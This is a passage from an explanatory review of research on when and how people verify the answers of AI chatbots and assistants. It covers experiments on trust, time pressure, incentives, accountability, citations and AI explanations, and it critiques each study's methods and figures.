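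Some of these reasons are sound. One respondent who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT left verification to another part of the team, which is sensible if those colleagues do check. Saving scrutiny for important tasks also looks efficient, but Lee and colleagues warn that people who don't practice on ordinary tasks may lose the skill they need for important ones. That loss could lower d in the formula over time.

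### Checking as a habit

The workers in that survey mostly gave reasons tied to a particular task. Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did and found that they mostly checked either everything or nothing. The 199 participants answered questions such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each page showed an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. They could use the web search button, consult other sources or ask the chatbot further questions.

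The browser extension logged the addresses of pages participants visited, but not what they read or typed there. The researchers sorted the pages into AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI search summaries, and ordinary web pages. Participants could delete addresses from the log, and some may have used a second browser to avoid being logged, so the figures may miss some checks.

Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so on just some of the questions. About 55% of participants opened such a page on any single question. If each person had decided independently each time with that probability, only five or six people would have checked all six answers and one or two would have checked none.

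Participants described themselves as more selective than that. 115 wrote that they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have been selective with other AI tools, which the 82 and 63 don't reflect. Even so, many people may think they choose which answers to check when they are largely following a habit.

Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened a web page (p = 0.92). Participants had little to alert them to wrong answers, because the researchers chose plausible ones that were common in misleading search results, and most participants knew little about the topics. People opened ordinary pages somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

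Trust was the strongest predictor among the attitudes and conditions the researchers measured. People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to open ordinary web pages and somewhat more likely to consult another AI. People who trusted them more were more likely to question the same chatbot again, which is a poor way to check it. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, though they treat it as prior trust. Someone who had just found several mistakes in the chatbot's answers would probably report less trust, so checking may have caused part of the link.

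Lee and colleagues found no link between general trust in AI and whether workers reported critical thinking, after accounting for their confidence in the AI on each task. The two studies may still be compatible. The trivia questions were all of one kind, so a person's general attitude was a reasonable guide to all of them, while workers who use AI for both spreadsheets and emails can trust it with one and not the other. In the survey of workers, people with more general trust in AI did feel that evaluating its output took less effort.

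#### Another AI or a web page

Opening ordinary web pages was not linked to higher accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This is partly because the study took its wrong options from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that confirmed the chatbot's mistake. Yazan and colleagues also think participants often settled for a single source that agreed with the chatbot.

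People who consulted another AI source more were more accurate when the chatbot was right, probably because the second AI reassured them. When the chatbot was wrong, which is when a check is most needed, the association was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.33).

Across all the questions, people who tended to use other AI sources were more accurate than people who didn't. But a given person did no better on the questions where they used those sources more than usual. The advantage may come from the kind of person who consults several AI tools rather than from consulting them. This evidence therefore only weakly supports Yazan and colleagues' recommendation to verify answers with other AI tools.

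#### A friendly tone

Half of the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers had the chatbot rewrite the neutral answers in this style while keeping the facts the same. People who saw the warm version checked about as often as the others, but their odds of agreeing with wrong answers were about twice as high (p = 0.03).

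Their accuracy on those questions was not significantly lower. This is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The warm tone also seemed to increase agreement with right answers by almost as much, although that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

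#### How far this applies to work

The study's participants were answering trivia for small payments, not doing their jobs. They were paid £12.50 an hour plus a bonus of £0.10 per question, equal to about 29 seconds of pay. If the chatbot was wrong half the time and a check found 60% of the errors, the bonus justified spending less than 9 seconds on a check. Many participants put in far more effort than that, perhaps because they were curious or conscientious, or because seeing the search button made them think they should.

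Workers can lose much more from an error than the study's participants could, but they also have deadlines and other tasks, and they usually know something about the subject. The sample was also unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the tracking extension. The study shows that habits can differ widely among people in the same situation, but an employer can't use it to estimate what share of the staff always check.

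### Misjudged expertise

In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who felt more familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot more often when it was wrong and were less accurate on those questions. They were more accurate when the chatbot was right. Familiarity seems to have made people readier to agree without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average familiarity was only about 2 on a seven-point scale, so the result concerns people who knew a little, not experts, whose knowledge should make errors easier to spot.

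Participants also had trouble judging where the chatbot would fail. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, which helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right. They rated the difficulty after each answer, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had found by checking. Knowledge of AI seemed more useful. People who said they understood terms such as "hallucination" and "token" didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found.

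In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the effect of professional experience depended on how accurate the AI was. With the 75% AI, recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience were about 3 percentage points more accurate than similar recruiters without AI, while less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing. With the almost perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained about 11 points and the others about 17. Experienced recruiters seem to have relied more on their own judgment, which helped only when the AI made enough errors for them to correct. These differences are uncertain because the comparisons split the sample into small groups.

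People can also be wrong about how good their checks are. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often felt highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of one round did not make their confidence more accurate in the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study, possibly the same one, in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed the fault. Someone who has run such a check may feel the work is safe, even though the check had almost no chance of finding that error.

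Faster checking can increase this confidence without improving accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people review the steps an AI agent has taken. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

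## Time pressure, incentives and accountability

The cost-benefit formula predicts that people will check less under a deadline, when time is scarcer, and more when a bonus increases the reward for checking. The evidence on bonuses mostly fits this prediction. Experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results about whether people in a hurry rely more on AI, partly because the researchers measured different things.

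### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants, some in a university laboratory and the rest online. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a correct one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

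A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared next to each puzzle. Participants could consult it freely or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answers. Hidden instructions, which varied at random from puzzle to puzzle, made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

In Study 1, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked without it. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

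The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because people tend to make the same mistakes unaided. People without the chatbot got more than half of their answers wrong, and many of those wrong answers were probably the same as the chatbot's. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points.

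Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny. They infer the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, so the label also covers people who had already made the same mistake on their own.

Relying on the chatbot wasn't necessarily foolish. It was right about half the time, and people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. By the same figures, having the chatbot would have lowered people's accuracy only if it had been right less than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The worry is that people seemed unaware of the chatbot's errors. Those with the chatbot reported an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not clearly fall as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

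People one standard deviation higher in trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong answers. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a short test of reasoning ability had less than a quarter of the odds.

The researchers told online participants not to use outside aids, and laboratory participants worked in private cubicles on the lab's computers. Participants could check an answer only by working out the puzzle themselves. The experiments therefore measure how closely people examined an answer but can't show whether they would have opened a source.

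### A 30-second limit

In Study 2, all 485 participants had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, which served as a comparison. Of these participants, 228 had a 30-second countdown for each puzzle and 257 had unlimited time.

The time limit made the puzzles harder. On the puzzle without the chatbot, 46.9% of people answered correctly without the limit and 32.6% with it. On the other puzzles, accuracy was 51.9% without the limit and 38.9% with it. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about equally often, 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it.

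Participants also followed the chatbot's right answers less often under the time limit (67.4%) than without it (80.3%). This is odd, because people in a hurry should be glad of a ready answer. Some may have run out of time, as they had only 30 seconds to read the puzzle, type a question, wait for the reply and enter an answer. Shaw and Nave scored unfinished puzzles as wrong. If these also counted as not following the chatbot, the figures understate how readily people accepted its answers. For example, if people ran out of time on one in ten of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, they followed it on about 80% of those they finished.

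Shaw and Nave also pooled the data from all their experiments and looked only at puzzles where people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under the time limit, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 6.2% of these cases, about 12 points less than without the limit. They rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong in another 13.8%, about 8 points more than without the limit. They followed the chatbot in the remaining 80% or so. This is higher than the 72.3% above, perhaps because the two analyses treat unfinished puzzles differently.

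From these data, Shaw and Nave calculate that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (odds ratio 3.19), but the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). It also compares people who followed the chatbot only with those who rejected its wrong answer and solved the puzzle. This leaves out people who rejected the answer but didn't find the right one, the group the time limit seems to have affected most. Without the limit, about three quarters of the people who rejected a wrong answer solved the puzzle, compared with fewer than a third with it. Time pressure therefore reduced people's ability to correct a wrong answer more clearly than it reduced their willingness to reject one.

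A reliable chatbot can offset the effect of a time limit. People who used it on at least two puzzles solved 71.3% of puzzles under the limit when it was right. Those who used it once or never solved 34.0% under the limit and 51.5% with unlimited time. But when the chatbot was wrong, its frequent users solved 12.1% under the limit. People chose how often to use it, and the frequent users trusted AI more, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

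### Pay and immediate feedback

Study 3 tested whether people would examine the chatbot's answers more closely if they were paid for accuracy. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

People given pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right answers. The d′ values in the table, calculated from the pooled rates, show that they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

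| Group in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Study 2, unlimited time | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

The negative value for the 30-second limit may only reflect unfinished puzzles. The difference between the two groups in Study 2 was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The improvement in Study 3 is much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance.

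The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback because the same people received both. Pay gives people a reason to make an effort, while feedback can reveal that the chatbot is often wrong, which is a reason to examine its answers even without a bonus. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus reduced overreliance among people who all received feedback, so money probably has some effect of its own, at least when combined with feedback. The distinction matters to employers because they can reward accuracy but can rarely tell staff within seconds whether an answer was right.

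Part of the improvement had little to do with the chatbot. Pay and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 points (from 42.4% to 64.2%) on the puzzle people did without the chatbot, but by only about 15 points (from 30.7% to 45.5%) when the chatbot was wrong. People seem to have worked harder on all the puzzles, and those who had already found the correct answer could more easily see that the chatbot's was wrong.

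Frequent users who received pay and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 84.8% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 40.6% when it was wrong. The effect of pay and feedback might grow in a longer task, since each person saw only six puzzles with the chatbot and had little chance to learn how often it was wrong.

### Pathologists under a countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that time pressure increased reliance on AI. They studied 28 people who work in pathology, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years of experience. The AI was an image-analysis model, not a chatbot. Participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with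 a 10-second countdown.

Since these answers are numbers, a person can accept the AI's advice in part. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI suggests 40%. A final estimate of 20% gives a weight of 0, because the pathologist ignored the advice. A final estimate of 40% gives 1, and 30% gives 0.5. The formula can also produce values outside this range. If the pathologist ends at 50%, beyond the AI's estimate, the weight is 1.5. To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a modified version:

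reliance = distance from first to final estimate ÷ (distance from first to final estimate + distance from final estimate to AI's estimate)

On this measure, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). However, the modified version ignores the direction of a change. If the pathologist moves from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, the formula gives 0.25, as if they had partly followed the advice. Ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made weeks apart therefore counts as some reliance, and people may be less consistent when they hurry. A second analysis, which estimated how much weight people gave to each number, also found more reliance on the AI under the countdown. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the person's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

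Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been sensible, because participants' own estimates were less accurate then. Without the AI, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 with one. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 points with no countdown and 12.2 with one.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumor cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of 560 assessments with the AI (about 7%), someone switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. These estimates were further from the truth under the countdown (27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4), but 19 cases in each group are too few to be sure of the difference.

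In another 29 assessments, the AI led people to correct an error. Around this threshold, it therefore led people into more errors than it helped them correct, although it made estimates more accurate on average. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it does not show that overreliance was rare.

### Access to a chatbot early or late in a task

A deadline also affects when people can make use of an assistant during a task. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 online participants to imagine they were on a city council. Participants had to write an essay explaining whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the water supply. They had seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness.

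Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes for the task, which had taken people in an early trial without a time limit about 20 minutes. Some could use a chatbot with access to all seven documents, either throughout the task or only in the first or last third. Others had no chatbot. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for made-up content, writing errors and repetition.

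| Access to the chatbot | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start scored higher than those who had it only at the end when the task lasted 10 minutes, but lower when it lasted 30. This overall reversal is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but early access was not reliably better than no chatbot in the short task, and no two groups differed reliably in the long one. Zhi and colleagues say in their summary that early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time, which is a stronger claim than these group comparisons justify.

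Their records of which documents people opened while writing come closer to source-checking than anything Shaw and Nave measured. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents, and people without it opened 3.6. They may have opened documents to look for arguments as well as to check facts. With more time, people who had the chatbot from the start opened only modestly more documents, while the increase was much larger for those who began on their own. People given more time may therefore not go back to the sources if an assistant has already summarized them.

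People who had the chatbot throughout the longer task were also worse at judging the documents, rating the trustworthiness of 34% of them correctly, compared with 44% among people without a chatbot. Of those with the chatbot, 38% said they used it mainly to confirm facts or clear up uncertainties, up from 28% in the short task. So they spent some of the extra time checking, but they did it through the chatbot and not directly in the documents.

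The experiment can't show whether people in a hurry accept more wrong answers. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so accepting what it wrote was usually safe. That may be why early access seemed to help under the tight deadline.

### Why the results differ

The experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Rosbach and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Neither found that people under time pressure switched to the AI's wrong answer more often. Reliance rose only on the sliding scale used by the pathologists, who could move their answers a few points toward the AI. Shaw and Nave used puzzles with one right answer, which don't allow small shifts, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one Rosbach and colleagues found.

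Getting the advice also took more effort for participants with a puzzle than for the pathologists, who saw the AI's estimate on the screen without having to ask for it. The puzzle participants had to type a question and wait, so the countdown made it harder to consult the chatbot as well as to check it. They consulted it slightly less often with the time limit (on 49.9% of puzzles) than without it (53.9%). People who had the chatbot only in the last third of Zhi and colleagues' 10-minute task also consulted it less, and 38% of them reported little or no use of it.

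A deadline also can't eliminate checks that people weren't making anyway. Participants in Study 2 followed about three quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers even without a time limit. The pathologists had their own expertise and gave it slightly more weight than the AI's estimate, so there was more independent judgment for a deadline to reduce.

If these explanations are right, deadlines should most harm the work of skilled people who normally check and whose software shows suggestions automatically. They should matter less for people who have to seek out the assistant and rarely question it. Nobody has tested this directly. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research on automation in which time pressure increased reliance in some tasks and reduced it in others, which suggests that the effect depends on the kind of work.

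### Having to justify the result

Employers can also hold someone accountable for the result. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, studied how this affects what they call AI complacency, an employee's tendency to knowingly neglect checking AI output. They ran six experiments in which a total of 1,370 participants imagined themselves in service jobs. One experiment used 160 actual retail workers.

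In the first experiment, participants played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing store, with the store's actual details available for comparison. Two posts contained planted errors. One said the store was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on every order, when only orders over $50 qualified. In the high-accountability group, participants read that they had to verify everything in the posts thoroughly, submit them to a manager and justify their decisions. The others read that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go straight to the client.

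People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent people were more likely to accept false posts. Each extra point of complacency was associated with about 75% higher odds of accepting the false opening hours and about 60% higher odds for the false shipping offer. Complacency was not clearly related to acceptance of the two accurate posts. Le and Kunz found similar links among the retail workers, who reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback, and in a third experiment with a car dealer's promotional email.

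The evidence that accountability prevents errors is weaker than it first appears. After controlling for complacency, Le and Kunz found no clear link between feeling accountable and accepting false output in any of three experiments. Among retail workers, accountability's indirect effect through complacency and its remaining direct effect ran in opposite directions and nearly canceled out. The main analyses also appear to use people's own ratings of how accountable they felt rather than their experimental group. Careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever their manager does.

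Even a clear difference between the groups would be hard to interpret, because the high-accountability group faced the prospect of a review and was also told to verify thoroughly. The instruction alone might explain any extra checking. The manager was fictional, so participants risked nothing by letting an error through. Real penalties can be much heavier and still not be fully effective, since court cases over invented citations continue.

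#### Shared work and results

A manager's review could even make workers less careful if they assume someone else will catch mistakes. Le and Kunz's fourth main scenario offers indirect evidence, with participants scheduling appointments at a clinic using an AI assistant that had overlooked a doctor's request for a break. Among those who had read that their work depended on a team, more complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI. Complacency made no clear difference among participants who worked independently.

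What an employer holds people accountable for may also matter. In another scenario, an AI-written letter wrongly blamed a customer's home power supply for a television fault. Some participants were told their employer would judge them by whether they followed the claims procedure, while others were told they would be judged by results such as customer satisfaction. Complacent participants were more inclined than others to trust incorrect AI output, but only among those told they would be judged on procedure.

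That doesn't necessarily mean employers should judge people by results alone. Workers could follow the procedure in the scenario without examining the letter closely. A procedure that required them to compare the letter with the technician's report might work better, particularly where errors are discovered months later or never.

### Workload

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have a countdown for each answer. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases. A worker with many tasks can move time between them, which a fixed limit per answer doesn't allow. An employee with 40 AI drafts to finish in eight hours has an average of 12 minutes for each. With 60 drafts the average falls to 8 minutes, but the employee can still spend 20 minutes on a contract by spending less on routine emails. However, the employee has to decide which drafts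 deserve the time, and may choose badly.

Le and Kunz tested workload in a scenario about a customer's refund. The customer had reported a missing charger, but the AI-generated request did not mention it. Some participants read that they had several other urgent tasks, and others that they had few requests and no pressing deadlines. The refund procedure was either simple or detailed.

A heavy workload did not clearly increase complacency by itself. Feeling less accountable went with more complacency mainly when the workload was heavy and the procedure was detailed. In the other three combinations of workload and procedure, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Le and Kunz suggest that people under strain shift attention away from checking when nobody holds them responsible for it. But participants had no other tasks waiting. They had only read that they were busy, and people who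 are actually busy may behave differently.

*Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which an AI assistant would give participants invented citations and misleading conclusions during a literature-review task. The researchers plan to vary time pressure and participants' ability to verify information, and to use system logs to record whether participants check.

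## Citations, source passages and explanations

Many AI assistants attach links to their answers. A link makes an answer easier to check, because the user doesn't have to search for a source. But it can also make the answer look as if someone has already checked it, which gives the user less reason to open the link.

In the cost-benefit formula, faster checking lowers c, while an answer that looks checked lowers the user's estimate of p, the chance that it is wrong. The assistant in the earlier example is wrong 10% of the time, and a check saves 7.2 minutes on average. If finding the source takes ten minutes without a link and four with one, the link makes the check worthwhile. But if the link also convinces the user that only 4% of the answers are wrong, the user expects a check to save only 2.9 minutes and skips it.

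Users could reasonably skip checking if answers with links really were wrong only 4% of the time, so it also matters how often the cited pages support the claims attached to them.

### Links that make checking cheaper

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations in the same experiment. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI model answered each question and was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages.

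| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

Without an explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so people became better at telling the two apart. The d′ values, calculated from the pooled rates, start below zero because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

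When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw links but didn't open any and 19.5% for people who saw no links. Tasks in which people opened a link took about a minute longer.

People chose whether to open a link, so those who did may have been more careful or doubtful from the start. Of those who opened one, 63% still gave Theta's wrong answer, although the page probably contained the right one.

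### Links that make an answer look checked

The largest record of what people do with cited links comes from Google searches. For *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. Google placed an AI summary above the results for 18% of their searches, and they clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a summary (26% of visits, compared with 16% without one).

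The 1% may be slightly too low because the researchers counted clicks only on the first three sources in each summary, and they collected the summaries in April, when Google may have cited different pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). They found that people still clicked on fewer results when a summary appeared, even after adjusting for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but they caution that this doesn't prove the summaries caused the difference. Many searches also don't need a check, since someone looking up the length of a film loses little if the answer is wrong.

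People open links more often when a researcher asks them to evaluate the answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked members of the public to rate their trust in a chatbot. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Kim and colleagues' participants had to find the right answer, and the 16 people in their preliminary study described their thoughts to a researcher as they did so.

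| Setting | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches (Pew Research Center) | Visits to pages with an AI summary in which someone clicked on a cited source | 1% |
| Rating a chatbot's answers (Ding and colleagues) | Answers with citations on which someone hovered over a citation | 9.8% |
| Judging accuracy (Ouyang and Narechania) | References clicked, for the assistant with the most clicks | About 12% |
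| Answering questions online (Kim and colleagues) | Questions with links on which someone opened a link | 25.8% |
| Answering questions while thinking aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Source clicks in the preliminary study | 63.8% |

The rates count different things, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. It suggests that laboratory figures greatly overstate how often people open links in everyday use. Habits also vary from person to person. In Kim and colleagues' online experiment, 189 of 308 participants never opened a link, and 45 opened one every time they could.

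People who ignore a chatbot's links may still check its answers in another way. In Yazan and colleagues' trivia experiment, many participants checked answers, but links supplied by the chatbot made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. Counting only clicks on citations would have missed nearly all of that checking.

#### Citations to irrelevant pages

Low click rates don't prove that links make people less careful, because people might accept the same answers just as readily without links. To compare the two cases, Ding and colleagues had 303 participants each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the participant's group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. These were bracketed numbers that showed a web address only when someone hovered over them. Some groups got pages relevant to the answer, while others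 got pages the system had found for earlier participants' questions, which usually had nothing to do with it.

Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. When people hovered over a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. An irrelevant citation therefore seems to have raised trust when people ignored it and, when they looked, left trust little different from having no citation.

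Random citations led to less trust than relevant ones, which is odd because the two looked identical until someone hovered over them, and participants did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers. Those few checks may explain the difference, and they could also have made people more suspicious of later answers. Alternatively, the people in each group may have differed. The comparison between none, one and five citations also appears to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

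Kim and colleagues tested whether people accepted more wrong answers, which Ding and colleagues did not. When they added links to wrong answers without explanations, people's confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%. Both changes fit the idea that links make an answer look checked. Yet people who saw links but didn't open them accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw no links. There is thus fairly good evidence that unopened links reassure people, but only weak evidence that they lead people to accept more errors.

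### Explanations and overreliance

Explanations made participants in Kim and colleagues' study more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Without links, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, multiplying the odds of acceptance by about 1.8, and acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. When an answer already had links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost 9 percentage points, which undid most of the benefit of the links.

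A link gives users something outside the assistant to compare with the answer, whereas an explanation is more text from the same system. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. In the preliminary study, nine of the 16 participants regarded ChatGPT's explanations as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. But such an explanation may be a plausible justification that has little to do with how the model produced the answer, and users can't tell the difference.

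Whether an explanation improves accuracy overall depends on how often the assistant is wrong. At Theta's error rate of 50%, people with links alone answered 52.6% of questions correctly, and people with links and an explanation answered 51.5% correctly. If the same acceptance rates applied to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would answer 69.2% correctly with links alone and 74.2% with links and an explanation. The explanation would improve overall accuracy but would still lead people to accept more of the assistant's errors.

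An explanation can also expose a mistake. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). The contradictions let people see the error without looking elsewhere, as did the highlighted path that ran through a wall in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes.

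The contradictions arose by accident, in only three questions. Those questions may have been easier than the others, which could explain part of the difference. About 70% of people accepted the answers anyway, so contradictions are not a dependable safeguard, even in explanations short enough to read in a minute.

### A whole document, three passages or an AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of support for people who had to check AI answers. The task resembles office work in which a person confirms details that an AI tool has extracted from documents. In the study, 162 members of the US public read tables of information about three news articles on threatened animals. Each table had five entries, such as the location of the study and its main finding. About 30% of the entries were wrong, including one that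 placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

Participants marked every entry as correct or incorrect. One group of 54 could open the whole article. Another 54 saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, based on the words they shared with the entry. The remaining 54 saw an explanation written by an AI model.

| Measure | Whole document | Three passages | AI explanation |
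|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow approximately from the rows above, given that 30% of the answers were wrong:

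wrong answers accepted = (answers accepted − correct judgments + 30%) ÷ 60%

Overall accuracy differed little between the groups, and the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the groups made very different mistakes. People with an AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, while people with three passages caught most of them but rejected more of the right ones. Irons and colleagues found that the group with AI explanations was significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than either of the other groups. It was just as confident in its judgments, and it trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the group with the whole document and 4.3 for the group with the passages).

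The calculated rates give a d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, of about 2.0 for the whole document, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the AI explanation. These rough values suggest that the type of support mainly changed how suspicious people were and had much less effect on this ability.

As with the invented users Ana and Ben, the best choice depends on the error rate and on which mistakes do more harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people accept and reject answers at the same rates as in the experiment. With AI explanations, they would make about 48 mistakes, compared with 100 with the whole document and 160 with the passages. But they would accept 30 of the 50 wrong answers, compared with 13 with the document and 10 with the passages. AI explanations would therefore be a poor choice for an employer who uses human checkers specifically to catch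 errors, even though overall accuracy would be very high.

#### Complex answers

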